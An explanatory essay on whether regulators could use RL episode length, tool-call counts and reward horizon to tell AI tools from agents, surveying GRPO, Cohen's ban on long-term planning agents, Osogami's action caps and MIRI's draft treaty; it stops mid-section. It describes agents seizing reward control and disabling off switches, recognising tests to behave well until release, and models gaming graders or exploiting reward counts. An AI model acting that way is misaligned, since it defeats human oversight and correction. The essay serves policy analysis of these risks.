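# Episode length, tool-call counts and reward horizon as quantities for regulating AI training

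## What are training episodes and reward horizons, and why would a regulator want to know them?

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by scoring what it does and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, apply it after pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. An episode, or rollout, is one attempt at a task during reinforcement learning, from the starting prompt to the end of the attempt. "Reward horizon" is a looser term for how much behaviour a reward covers, meaning both how long after an action the score arrives and how far back the training algorithm applies that score when it adjusts the model.

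Engineers chose these quantities for engineering reasons, but regulators might also use them. Some proposals for AI law would permit systems built as tools and restrict systems trained to act on their own over long tasks. Regulators would need a way to tell the two apart, and these numbers from the training run are one candidate. No law or treaty draft yet uses them as a regulatory trigger.

### How scores change a model

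Training starts from a task, which Barber and Denain describe as a prompt plus a grader, usually an automatic one. They interviewed 18 people in the industry for a newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI. Each task has an environment, which consists of the actions the model can take and the surroundings that determine what those actions do. In a typical task, the prompt asks the model to fix a bug in a software repository, the model can run commands, and the grader runs the repository's tests. The model makes several attempts, the grader scores each one, and the training algorithm uses the scores to change the model's parameters.

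A widely used algorithm for that last step is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It needs no outside standard of what a good score is, because it compares attempts at the same task with each other. Small numbers are enough to follow it. Suppose a model makes four attempts at a maths problem, and a checker gives 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The scores are 1, 0, 0, 1. Their average is 0.5, and subtracting it leaves +0.5, −0.5, −0.5, +0.5. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread, which here also happens to be 0.5. Each attempt ends up with a number, its "advantage":

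advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

The four advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. The algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the text of the first and fourth attempts more probable and the text of the second and third less probable. It also limits the size of each update and penalises the model for drifting too far from a reference copy.

GRPO gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in an attempt the same advantage. If the first attempt contained a mistake that the model later corrected, the update makes both the mistake and the correction more likely. GRPO still works because it trains on many groups, and mistakes appear more often in attempts that fail.

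If only one of the four attempts had succeeded, its advantage would have been about +1.73 and the three failures would have had about −0.58 each, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly. If all four succeed or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) used measured success rates on about 216,000 maths problems to estimate that this happens in 44% of groups of eight attempts. Several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted tasks that a model already solves at least 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 tries. A long task that a model always fails is useless for this kind of training, however valuable the skill would be.

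### One long answer, or many turns

In the simplest episodes, the model writes once and stops. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a large run of this kind. The model, R1-Zero, received a question in maths, coding or logic and wrote out its reasoning and a final answer. It made 16 attempts per question. Fixed rules checked the answer and the layout of the text, but nothing scored the reasoning. DeepSeek capped each attempt at 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 training steps, then at 65,536 tokens, about the length of a short novel, for the last 2,200.

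Researchers disagree about how to count the length of an episode in which the model gives a single response. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) gives such an episode a horizon of T = 1, because the model sees a prompt, takes one action (the whole answer), and the episode ends. *Agent-R1* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) treats each token of the answer as an action, and by that count the same episode has a horizon of thousands.

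In a multi-turn episode, what the model does next depends on what came back from the step before, which is not true of the maths answer. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-Turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Ammanabrolu, 2025) gives an abridged example from a coding task. A user has reported that a function in a Python library ignores its filter setting. The model runs a command that searches every file for the function's name, and the computer returns a list of four files. The model then searches again within one folder, writes a file of code, and submits. The grader gives a final reward of 1.

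Researchers describe such an episode as a partially observable Markov decision process. The name is heavier than the idea. There is a true state of the world, here the whole repository and the machine it runs on, and the model never sees all of it. It acts, the state changes, and it receives an observation, such as the list of files. Wang and Ammanabrolu write the set-up in one line:

(S, A, T, R, Ω, O, γ)

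The letters stand for the states, the actions, the rule for moving from one state to the next, the rewards, the possible observations, the rule relating observations to states, and a discount factor that can make later rewards count for less. The default discount factor is 1, which means no discounting.

*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that agentic training keeps the GRPO rule but replaces the single answer with a whole sequence of turns. The four scores above could belong to four attempts at the coding task, where Wang and Ammanabrolu did use groups of four. An advantage of +1 would then go to every token the model wrote in every turn of a successful attempt. The sum leaves out text that came back from the computer, since the model did not write it. *BIRD-RL* (2026), on training models to work with databases, applies GRPO to full multi-turn attempts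 in its last stage and rewards only the final solution. Its developers avoided scores for intermediate steps because, in their tests, such scores could teach the model to game the grader.

### Four numbers from a training run

The coding task and the maths answer can both end in a single score of 1 or 0, and the same algorithm can process both, but they differ in four quantities.

**Episode length** is how much happens between the start and end of an attempt. One can measure it in turns, tokens or clock time. A turn is one output of the model followed by one response from its environment. The abridged coding episode has four turns. The R1-Zero maths answer has one turn of up to 65,536 tokens.

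**The tool-call count** is the number of times in an episode that the model uses outside software and gets a result back. The coding episode has three tool calls before the model submits, and the maths answer has none.

**Reward delay** is the gap between an action and the reward that depends on it. In the coding episode, the first search comes three turns before the score. Developers can change this gap without changing the task. In a text adventure game, Wang and Ammanabrolu gave one reward every 10.22 steps when they rewarded only finishing, and one every 1.17 steps when they also rewarded progress along the way.

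**The credit-assignment horizon** is how far back from a reward the algorithm directly adjusts actions. Under GRPO with a single final score, it covers the whole episode, so the opening search in the coding task gets the same credit as the last command.

The last two need not move together, as *DeepSeekMath* shows. In one variant, a separate model scores each step of a solution as well as the result (a process reward, as against an outcome reward given once at the end). The first score arrives after the first step, so the delay is very short. But the algorithm credits each token with the sum of all the scores that follow it, so the score for the last step still affects the credit given to the opening words. A developer who reported only the short delay would therefore describe the training poorly.

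A regulator would most like to know a fifth quantity, the optimisation horizon, which is how far ahead the consequences lie that training actually rewards the model for causing. Nobody can read this off a log, so the other four quantities serve as proxies, mainly because they can be counted.

### Why the training run, and not the model

The policy idea behind these quantities is to distinguish AI tools from AI agents. Anthony Aguirre's essay Keep The Future Human defines "Tool AI" as AI that people can use and control, and contrasts it with systems that are at once autonomous, general and highly capable. A regulator may struggle to tell a tool from an agent because the two can share an architecture and take the same amount of computation to train.

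Cheng and colleagues trained one small open model, Qwen3-4B, with the same software on school maths, search questions, simulated household chores and simulated online shopping. With prompting alone, the model completed about 3% of the household tasks in a test set of unfamiliar settings. After GRPO training on such tasks, it completed about 75%. The training changed neither the architecture nor the number of parameters, so a rule based on those would treat the two versions as identical.

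The episode length a developer allows can also affect how much a model gains from training. When Wang and Ammanabrolu capped coding episodes at 10 tool calls, training did not improve the model's success rate, which stayed at 3%. With a cap of 40, the trained model reached 22%, compared with 4% for the untrained model under the same cap. The evidence is thin, because there were only 25 test tasks and the longer episodes also allowed twice as much text. The result is still what one would expect, since a model limited to 10 tool calls cannot practise a repair that needs 40.

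*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (November 2026) gives evidence both for and against the idea that tools can be told from agents by their training. It reports on a model whose developers first concentrated on hard reasoning problems, without tool-use data. Given the same introductory agent training as a rival model from the Qwen family, the model did much worse on most agent benchmarks. This supports the idea, because skill at reasoning did not simply turn into skill at acting. But the developers closed much of the gap by adding tool-use examples during pretraining, before any reinforcement learning. The version with those examples also learned more steadily and got further once reinforcement learning began. A regulator looking only at episode lengths and tool calls would have missed the effect of these pretraining examples.

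### What a developer could declare

A declaration here is a developer's statement to a regulator or treaty body about how it trained a model or plans to train one. Developers could declare the four quantities without inventing new measurements, because they already have much of the information on file.

Some of this information is in the configuration, the list of settings that starts a run. A sample in nano-verl's *Interaction System for Multi-turn RL Training*, the manual for one training package, allows the model and the simulated user at most ten turns each. The code in Swift's *Multi-turn Training* numbers each turn and stops the episode when the count reaches the cap. The choice of cap can affect how well a model learns. In *AgentGym-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a model allowed ten turns from the outset improved quickly and then collapsed, while one held to five learned steadily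 but plateaued. Raising the cap in stages gave the best results, so a declaration that gave a single turn cap would misdescribe that run.

The logs record what happened in training, as opposed to what the settings allowed. The software in Twinkle's *Multi-Turn Rollout* returns the turns in every episode, the reason the episode stopped and whether the system cut it short. Cheng and colleagues' Agent-R1 package goes further, recording for each step what the model saw, what it did, what came back, what reward it got and what it saw next. An inspector could use records like these to count turns and tool calls and work out the delay before each reward. The credit-assignment horizon is harder to determine because it depends on how the algorithm spreads a reward over earlier actions, so the inspector would also need the training code.

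A regulator would also need a way to check that a declaration is true. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes one method for checking declared training in general, in which the verifier picks two neighbouring saved versions of the model at random, repeats the training between them and sees whether the result matches. A footnote to its discussion of such checks makes an exception for training that generates its own data as it goes, such as online reinforcement learning. That exception covers GRPO, where the model learns from attempts it writes itself.

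## Who has proposed limits on how far ahead an AI plans or how long it acts alone?

Since 2024, several researchers have proposed limits on how far ahead an AI system may plan or how long it may act alone. None of the proposals below sets a maximum length for a training episode. The closest are a cap on the number of actions a deployed agent may take and a draft treaty that would allow only approved methods in medium-sized training runs.

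### Banning agents that plan far ahead

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, a short article in *Science*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) asked governments to ban sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents". The article's five authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two well-known AI researchers.

An algorithm counts as a long-term planning agent if its designers built it to produce plans, and to prefer plan A to plan B when it expects A to be "more conducive to a given goal over a long time horizon". The host of a Center for AI Policy podcast read this definition to its lead author, Michael Cohen, in September 2024. Cohen added that the central example in current research is a reinforcement-learning agent with a long horizon. The definition doesn't specify how long "long" is, so an inspector could not use it to decide whether a horizon of a day or a year is too long.

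The concern is that such an agent could benefit from removing human control. People control its reward and may at some point withhold it. An agent that seized control of the reward could set it to the maximum, and would then benefit from stopping anyone who might interfere.

A simple example shows why the horizon matters. Suppose an agent earns one point a day, and each day there is a 1% chance that people switch it off for good before it earns that day's point. If only today's point counts, disabling the off switch raises the expected reward from 0.99 to 1. If the next 1,000 days count, the expected reward rises from about 99 to 1,000. A takeover that disabled the switch but lost ten points of work would therefore lower the expected reward over one day and raise it by about 890 points over 1,000 days.

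The argument depends on several assumptions, which Cohen went through on the podcast. The agent must form hypotheses about the world at least as well as people do, and seek out information when the benefits outweigh the downsides. It must be unable to rule out that tampering with its reward signal would benefit it, and experimenting with that signal must have little downside. A takeover must also be possible. Cohen accepted that some long-term planners could be harmless or even "magnificent", but said that nobody knows how to make them reliably.

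I don't expect every reader to accept the assumption about tampering, and Cohen himself found it much less plausible for people. Many people would refuse to enter a machine that gave them any experience they liked. He argues that AI agents are different because reinforcement learning selects whatever actions raise reward, and an agent open to more hypotheses about where reward comes from will be better at raising it. One can reply that a system shaped by reward need not end up pursuing reward, and that an agent trained only on tasks lasting an hour may never learn to plan for next year. Cohen complained that academics more often dismiss the argument as speculation than say which step they reject.

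Cohen and colleagues think testing would probably miss the danger in a sufficiently capable agent. If testers give the agent a real chance to escape, it may succeed. If they give it a fake one, it may recognise the test and behave well until its release. Cohen expected such tricks to work for a while on agents that cannot spot them, but even years of good results on those agents would not show how agents that can spot them will behave.

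Because Cohen and colleagues distrust tests of the finished agent, they would identify dangerous agents by the resources used to train them. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, quotes their rule that a system is "dangerously capable" if it was trained with enough resources to potentially have the dangerous abilities. Osogami points out that they do not say how much is enough, and that training compute is the only specific criterion they suggest. On the podcast, Cohen proposed estimating both the resources and the "training regime" needed to produce such an agent. A regime could include episode length, but the only number he discussed was a count of computing operations, with an exponent in the twenties or perhaps the thirties.

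The ban therefore applies to a kind of system defined by its planning horizon, and uses training resources to identify which systems of that kind are too dangerous to build. Cohen conceded that the ban would cover some harmless systems. He hoped research would narrow the ban, but he doubted that anyone could draw a very tight boundary around the dangerous systems and thought waiting for one was too risky.

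He would exempt systems that purely imitate people, however well they do it, because their actions would be no more effective than those of the people they copy. The exemption is fragile, since he also thought developers might retrain an imitator towards another objective and bring out abilities it had not been using. DeepSeek did something similar when it used reinforcement learning to train R1-Zero to reason. A forum post, *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, favours pure language modelling and would accept reinforcement learning only where it does not greatly increase capability. Applying that rule requires no measure of horizon, but R1-Zero's long maths answers would count against the model even though they involve no tool calls.

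### Ending the episode before its effects get out

Cohen has also proposed Boxed Myopic AI, a design that uses the end of the episode as the safety measure. The agent works in a sealed room with a person and tries to maximize only the reward from the current episode. To leave, the person presses a button, which ends the episode before the door opens. The agent may be able to predict how its answers could change the outside world, but those changes can't raise its reward because they happen after the episode ends.

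The boxed-agent design would allow a conversation of a thousand turns if nothing outside the room could affect the score. It would rule out an agent limited to ten tool calls on the open internet if the agent could use one of those calls to alter the system that scores it. A regulator seeking this protection would therefore have to check what the agent can reach during an episode, as well as how long the episode lasts. Cohen acknowledged that a boxed agent's inability to interact with the economy at high frequency is a commercial drawback.

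Bengio and colleagues have since proposed a more thorough alternative in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would build theories to explain what it observes and answer questions about them, with an explicit measure of its uncertainty. It is not meant to pursue goals in the world, so there is no action limit to set. However, a person or program could make it part of an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve a goal, carrying out the answer and reporting the result. A rule about how developers train the system would not be enough to prevent this.

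Aguirre is less strict about autonomy, since a system exceeds his limit only if it is also general and highly capable. A driverless car acts on its own for hours but stays within the limit because it can only drive. Tool-call counts might help a regulator judge how autonomous a system is, but not how general it is, and a long episode in a narrow task could easily mislead the regulator.

### Capping actions in use

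Osogami, a researcher at IBM, proposes limiting the number of actions an agent takes before a person steps in. He considers training compute an insufficient measure because much of an agent's reasoning ability can come from computation at the time of use. Limiting that computation would be awkward, since an agent can store the results of one run and use them in another, and several people can run copies of the same agent in parallel. An agent affects the world through its actions, which its own software can record.

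His basic rule is that agents may take up to T actions in a row once there is enough evidence that all sequences of T−1 actions carry very low risk. Developers or deployers would file three things with a regulator:

- the action space, meaning a description of everything the agent may do on its own;
- the autonomy limit, meaning the longest sequence it may carry out before a person intervenes, with an explanation of how the developer counts it;
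- the safety evidence for shorter sequences, such as test results and records of past use.

The regulator would review the filings and decide whether to allow deployment. Limits would differ by type of agent, so an agent that controls machinery might get a lower limit than one that writes documents. An agent that reached its limit could consult a person and continue under careful supervision.

Osogami suggests counting only actions with tangible outside effects, such as calls to other software or interactions with people and physical systems, and leaving out single tokens and internal reasoning. Under this method, R1-Zero's long maths answer would add almost nothing to the count, while each command in the coding task would probably add one. This handles long reasoning without tools more sensibly than a limit on tokens would. It also gives developers considerable control over the number, because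 they define both the actions and how to count them. Osogami expects developers to choose definitions that let their agents do useful work. They might equally choose definitions that make a long task look short, for instance by putting many operations into one command.

When several agents work together, Osogami would count their actions jointly. He represents their work as an action graph, which shows every agent's actions and how they depend on one another. A graph of N actions is acceptable if all graphs of N−1 actions are known to carry very low risk. Ten agents that each make 50 tool calls on a shared project would produce a graph of 500 actions, so they could not stay under a limit of 100 by dividing up the work. A central controller could count the actions, or the agents could report them to each other. Osogami has no solution for agents that cooperate without anyone having arranged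 it.

All of these limits apply to how an agent operates, and Osogami wants them to apply regardless of how developers built it. A developer could train a model on episodes of 1,000 tool calls and then deploy it with a limit of 20. The developer would comply with his rule, even though the model had been trained on the long tasks that a training limit would be meant to prevent. Anyone who obtained the model's parameters could remove the limit.

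### Does safety at 99 actions carry over to 100?

Osogami gives the reasoning behind his rule in an appendix. Let g be an unknown function that measures how dangerous a sequence of actions is, with anything at or below zero acceptable. He assumes that g cannot change faster than the distance between two sequences, and for the simple rule that distance is the difference in their lengths. One extra action can then raise g by at most 1. If every sequence of T−1 actions scores −1 or lower, every sequence of T actions scores 0 or lower:

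g(T−1) ≤ −1, therefore g(T) ≤ 0

This argument justifies only one extra action, so it can't be repeated like a mathematical induction to reach any length. To allow T+1 actions, the regulator needs to know that sequences of T actions score −1 or lower, but the line above establishes only that they score 0 or lower. Evidence for the lower score has to come from observation. Osogami suggests using agents at the new length for a period, then extending the limit if their behaviour justifies it.

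I think a period without trouble can prove much less than the rule requires. If an agent completes a million runs without a catastrophe, the usual statistical estimate is that the chance of one is below about three in a million per run, with 95% confidence. Even that estimate assumes the runs are independent and resemble future use. At a rate of three in a million, an agent that ran a billion times a year would cause about 3,000 catastrophes a year.

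It would also be impossible to check "all" sequences of a given length. An agent with ten possible actions has 10²⁰ different sequences of twenty actions, so the evidence always comes from a tiny sample. Osogami warns that advanced agents may recognise tests, or behave harmlessly until a date after their deployment. Either behaviour would make the sample unrepresentative, so both are reasons to doubt his own third filing.

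A harmful plan may also show no harm until its last step. In a theft that takes 40 actions, for example, the first 39 might gather passwords and open accounts, and the last might move the money. Records of 39-action runs would contain no thefts. Osogami excludes this case by assuming that no single action leads to catastrophe if it follows a sequence already known to be very safe. He says empirical studies have to verify this assumption. But to verify it, an inspector would need to see how close the world had come to disaster after 39 actions, and Osogami chose to count actions because nobody can observe the state of the world that well.

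Small steps can add up to a large risk. Suppose each extra action adds one in ten million to a run's chance of causing a catastrophe, and a regulator requires a million clean runs at every length. At five actions, the expected number of catastrophes in a million runs is 0.5, so the regulator would probably see none. At thirty actions, the expected number is three. The regulator would then have good evidence for stopping, but only after the disasters that the rule was supposed to prevent had happened.

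The method makes more sense for harms that people can survive and repair, such as deleted files or mistaken payments, because people can then treat failures at one length as a warning of worse ones at the next. Osogami wants to prevent human extinction, where there may be no second chance. He claims that longer sequences put more outcomes within an agent's reach, including more dangerous ones, but not that length measures risk directly. He also excludes actions that could be catastrophic by themselves, presents the rule as a baseline for further research, and would use it alongside training compute. He accepts that the rule would slow the growth of autonomy and says this is intended.

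### Approving the training methods

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, has drafted a treaty that would regulate training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations that make up training, and would require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. These monitored runs could use only techniques on an approved list, which the coalition's technical body would maintain.

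The draft's definition of AI methods includes reinforcement-learning algorithms, so a developer could use GRPO in the middle band only if it were on the list. The draft also treats any training of a model that already existed when the treaty took effect as "post-training", for which MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 gives a lower ceiling of 10²³ FLOP. Training an existing chatbot to act as an agent would be subject to that ceiling.

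A list of approved training techniques could limit episode length, but MIRI has not proposed using it that way. Neither the definitions in MIRI's draft nor its article on research mentions episode length, turn caps or reward delay. If the list contained only "GRPO", it would permit training on both a single long maths answer and a coding task with hundreds of tool calls. An entry such as "GRPO, with no more than 20 turns per episode" would permit the first but not the second. The technical body would first have to decide that a turn cap is part of a technique rather than a setting developers can change freely.

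Article VIII of the draft restricts research into improvements in training methods that would significantly raise the abilities of general-purpose systems towards superintelligence, or drastically cut the computation needed to build them. It does not name reinforcement learning, but a new method for training on very long tasks could be covered if its effects were large enough. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal if it did not advance general abilities. MIRI's 2026 summary keeps this approach and adds no test based on horizon.

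In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) examines how governments could check compliance with bans on AI research, deliberately leaving open which research to ban. In one of his 28 mechanisms, an AI system reviews a company's code and experiment logs and reports only possible violations, such as a novel training algorithm. With the same access, it could presumably also read a cap on the number of turns. Inspectors would still need to know that every review took place and that the reviewing system was competent and not sabotaging the process.

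Small experiments would be harder to police. Scher cites an estimate that around half of the algorithmic innovations used in the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less than about 10²¹ FLOP to develop. That is a tenth of the level at which MIRI's monitoring would begin. Researchers could use runs that the approved list does not cover to work out how to train on longer episodes, although Article VIII might still forbid the work.

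The draft's restrictions on research are its most contentious feature. In the 2026 conference version, Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "normally a bad idea", but defend them by arguing that better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by about a factor of three each year. A fixed limit on computation would therefore permit steadily more capable systems. At that rate, after four years, 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what once took about 8 × 10²⁵. This is a good argument for regulating methods as well as scale, if one accepts the treaty's aim, but it does not help decide which methods belong on the list.

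They also consider the objection that governments could abuse powers to monitor training and track researchers. They answer that the present course is worse, because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of superintelligence. Someone who thinks superintelligence is far off, or that many companies would have it at once, has less reason to accept the risk of government abuse.

They partly concede the last objection. The treaty relies on capable AI continuing to need large training runs, and they see early signs that this is changing, in models that become more capable when given more computation during use. The draft's definition of methods excludes anything that does not change a model's parameters, such as prompting. A company could therefore run a lawfully trained model for a month in a program that repeatedly prompted it for its next action, without using any technique that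 needed to be on the list.

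## What counts as one episode, one turn and one tool call?

A rule that permitted "GRPO, with no more than 20 turns per episode" would depend on how its drafters defined a turn and an episode. Researchers use both words in several ways, and they don't agree on what a tool call is either. For example, Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm Capabilities*, a guide to a feature of the Chinese company's Kimi models, describes a main agent that oversees 15 steps while the subagents it launches, up to 300 of them, work through as many as 4,000. An inspector could honestly record the length of that job as 15 steps or 4,000.

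### Where one episode stops and the next starts

The most practical way to define an episode is by what the training code resets. Before each attempt, the code might restore the files to their original state, erase the transcript of what the model has read and written, and delete any notes the model kept. But developers can do any of these without the others.

Research teams differ in how they count episodes when a model carries information from one job to the next. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) describes training tasks in which a model makes purchases for a customer over six sessions, which together count as one episode. Between sessions the software clears the transcript but keeps the model's files, so the model has to write down what the customer wants and what it has already bought. In *Delivered, Not Used* (2026), an agent attempts 500 software repairs in a row. Each repair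 gets its own machine and counts as a separate episode, even though the agent's memory carries over.

The word "rollout" is also ambiguous. Many researchers use it to mean an episode, but Chen et al. (2026) train on long rollout sequences that each contain many episodes. In some episodes the model solves a task, and in others it updates its record of its surroundings to do better on later tasks. The training covers the whole sequence.

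Sometimes a full reset is impractical. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026) reports that restoring a phone to its original state takes several minutes, which is too slow for large-scale training. The software therefore only returns to the home screen after each episode, and changes to files or the clipboard may carry over into the next one. Its developers occasionally carry out full resets, but these cannot undo what the agent did outside the phone, such as posting on social media.

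Other researchers remove the resets on purpose. Romain Froger and co-authors did this in *No Reset*, which Voss (2026) describes in *Persistent Agents Need Sequential RL to Perform*. They turned two existing benchmarks into sequences of tasks and found that agents became less reliable as old files, history and mistakes piled up. They then trained agents on whole sequences so that the agents could learn how earlier actions limit later ones. An inspector would find one very long episode in such a sequence by counting resets, but many short ones by counting tasks.

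Developers have practical reasons to train models without the usual resets between episodes. In *CRONOS* (2026), robot-control models had to perform four tasks in a row without stopping. Models trained with and without resets did about equally well on the first task. On the second, one of the models, OpenVLA, succeeded 40% of the time after training without resets and 26% after ordinary episodic training, and the gap widened on later tasks. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026), though, carrying state over generally helped five research agents reach valid solutions sooner but did not consistently improve their final results.

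### The span that training actually rewards

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguished two meanings of "episode" in his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*. The intuitive episode is the unit people would naturally pick, such as one game or one conversation. The "incentivized episode" is the span of time over which training actively pushes a model to care about the results of its actions, so a model that ignored them would do worse in training. Carlsmith warned against assuming the two are the same without looking closely at how training works.

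A made-up case based on the phone agent shows how they can differ. Suppose GRPO compares four attempts at one task, each on its own phone. Two of the phones still hold a useful list of contacts that an earlier attempt left. The attempts on those two phones succeed and the others fail, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Suppose also that an agent that finds a list tends to add to it. Both successful attempts then update the list, and the algorithm makes updating more likely, even though the updates didn't help those attempts and will instead help the next attempt on each phone.

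So training can favour an action that pays off only after the episode has ended, even though the algorithm never passes a reward from one episode back to another. A log would show four short episodes, but the incentivized episode, another name for the optimisation horizon, would be longer. Full resets between attempts would prevent this particular effect, so a list of what survives between attempts is almost as informative as the length of each attempt.

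The incentivized episode can also be shorter than the span between resets in the code. If ten unrelated repairs share a workspace, but each has its own score and nothing done in one affects the others, training gives the model no reason to plan across all ten.

### Early stops and late starts

An episode may end because the model has finished or because it has reached a limit. In *RC-GRPO* (Zhong, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), an attempt ends when the model issues a command meaning "done" or reaches the maximum number of turns. If a task takes 60 turns and the cap is 50, the log will contain only episodes of 50 turns or fewer, so their average length will understate how many turns the task takes.

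Several limits can apply at once. The repair agent in *Delivered, Not Used* can take up to 250 steps and run for up to 1,200 seconds. It can use all 250 steps only if they average no more than 4.8 seconds each. If each step takes ten seconds, the time limit ends the episode after about 120 steps. A faster computer would then allow more steps per episode under the same settings.

The starting point can move as well. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes training ROME, an open model for coding and similar work, on tasks that it almost always failed. The software replays most of a successful attempt and lets the model take over near the end. Once the model can finish from there, the software moves the starting point back. If a solution has 40 tool calls and the model makes only the last one, the episode could count as one call, because that is all the model did, or as 40, because the final reward depends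 on the whole sequence. The choice is even harder because the method also trains the model to imitate the replayed actions.

The same team discards attempts spoiled by technical faults, such as a tool that stops responding, and starts again from the same initial state. A developer could calculate the average episode length with or without the discarded attempts. Long attempts seem likely to run into more faults, and if they do, leaving out the discarded ones lowers the average.

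### Three meanings of "turn"

In everyday use, a turn in a conversation is one message from a person and the reply. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of long data-analysis jobs, counts turns this way and counts the agent's steps separately. On average, agents took 4.3 fewer steps per user turn in the late part of a job than in the early part. An inspector therefore couldn't use a fixed multiplier to convert between turns and steps, even within one job.

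Training code more often counts the model's outputs, whether or not a person is involved. Zhong and colleagues mix the two approaches by defining each turn as containing a user's query and one tool call. This definition suits the benchmark they use, but it is unclear how to apply it to an agent that receives one request and then works alone for an hour.

The ROME team uses a unit it calls an interaction chunk. A chunk runs from one contact with the environment to the next and usually ends in a tool call, so it includes all the reasoning that led to that call. *Let It Flow* argues that a single token is too small a unit because the vast majority have no effect outside the model, and that a whole attempt is too large because it contains many separate decisions.

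The choice matters to the training itself, because ROME's developers discount rewards by the chunk. A chunk's share of the final reward is:

share = γ^Δ × final reward

Here Δ is the number of chunks between that chunk and the end, and γ is the discount factor. With γ at 0.99, an action 20 chunks before the end is credited with about 82% of the reward. If those 20 chunks contained 4,000 tokens and the algorithm discounted by the token, the same action would be credited with less than a trillionth of 1%. A regulator would learn almost nothing from a declared discount factor of 0.99 unless the declaration also named the unit.

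Counting chunks, like Osogami's count of outside actions, keeps a long maths answer from looking like a long task, because the whole answer is one chunk. Its weakness is that a chunk can end in a very small action or a very large one.

### Calls in parallel and calls inside programs

A model can issue several tool requests in one message. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report by Moonshot AI's Kimi Team, includes a demonstration in which the model analyses 24 hours of video-game footage. In one message it launches 32 subagents, one for each video file. Later it reads 32 files in one batch, then launches nine more subagents in another to cut clips. An inspector would count three tool calls by batch or 73 by request.

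The gap widens when a model calls tools through a program. *ProgAgent* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of using tools. With direct tool calling, the model requests an action, reads the result and requests the next one. With programmatic tool calling, it writes a short program that can call many tools, repeat steps and handle errors. The program keeps the results in its own memory, and the model sees only what the program prints. A single turn can therefore contain dozens of calls, most of which never appear in the model's transcript.

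Li and colleagues trained small models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, by each method. The models trained on programs did better than those trained on direct calls, even when the test required direct calls. This is a problem for any limit on turns, because a developer could train a model in a format that packs many calls into each turn, and the model could then use what it learned in a format that spreads them out.

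Another of Li and colleagues' results overstates the advantage of programs over direct calls. They made the same tasks harder by enlarging the databases and files that the model had to search. As these grew, the share of tasks that a large model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, solved at least once in eight tries fell from 95% to 42% with direct calls but stayed above 90% with programs. However, they had kept only tasks that this same model solved at least once in eight tries using programs, which all but guaranteed a high score for programs.

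An inspector can count the tool calls inside a program if they pass through software that records them. The ProgAgent system has a component that forwards every call from the program to the right tool, and this component could keep such a record. But a program can often do the same work without a registered tool. If it opens 40 files with the programming language's own commands, the component would record no calls because none pass through it.

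### Who is doing the counting when agents launch agents?

Moonshot's figures of 15 and 4,000 steps describe Kimi K2.6 in use, and the company uses the unit loosely. In the same guide, it describes workflows of "up to 4,000 steps" and advertises "more than 4,000 tool calls". The report on the earlier K2.5 is the better source for training.

*Kimi K2.5* describes a main agent, the orchestrator, that learns by reinforcement learning when to split up a job and what to delegate. The subagents are earlier saved versions of the model, which Moonshot froze so that training does not change their parameters. The algorithm treats their reports as observations, much like results from a search engine. Moonshot did this partly because a project can succeed despite a careless subagent or fail despite several good ones, so the final score can't show which agent deserves the credit.

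Training adjusts only the orchestrator's steps, which is a reasonable argument for counting only those. But the orchestrator is rewarded for the result of everyone's work, so it learns to run a project much larger than its own list of actions. The subagents also improve performance. On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, Moonshot limited the orchestrator to 15 steps and each subagent to 100. The team scored 78.4%, compared with 60.6% for K2.5 alone, and a count of the orchestrator's steps would leave out most of the work behind the higher score.

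During training, Moonshot limits neither the orchestrator's steps alone nor everyone's steps added together. It uses a measure called critical steps:

critical steps = sum over all stages of (main agent's steps + steps of the slowest subagent)

A stage is one action by the main agent, either using a tool itself or launching a group of subagents. If it launches ten subagents that each take 100 steps, the stage counts as 101 critical steps, the same as if it had launched only one. Osogami's action graph, which counts all agents' actions jointly, would give about 1,000.

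The measure works well for Moonshot's purpose, which was to reduce waiting time. A regulator might also learn something about planning from it, because a hundred subagents that each look up one fact are not carrying out a hundred-step plan. But as a legal limit it would not restrict extra subagents, so long as none took longer than the slowest one already running. A developer could do many times more work in an episode and still declare the same number.

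Moonshot also found that its model would exploit a badly chosen count. Early in training, Moonshot gave the orchestrator extra reward for launching subagents, because otherwise it tended to do everything itself. This rewarded launching many subagents with nothing useful to do, so Moonshot added a reward for subtasks that the subagents finished. It reduced both extra rewards to zero over the course of training. A developer who built a legal limit into the reward should expect similar behaviour, because the model would learn to keep the official count low in whatever way loses the least reward.

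### One software repair, counted eleven ways

Suppose a user reports that a program drops the time zone when it exports dates. An agent in training receives the report and a copy of the code, and sends nine messages:

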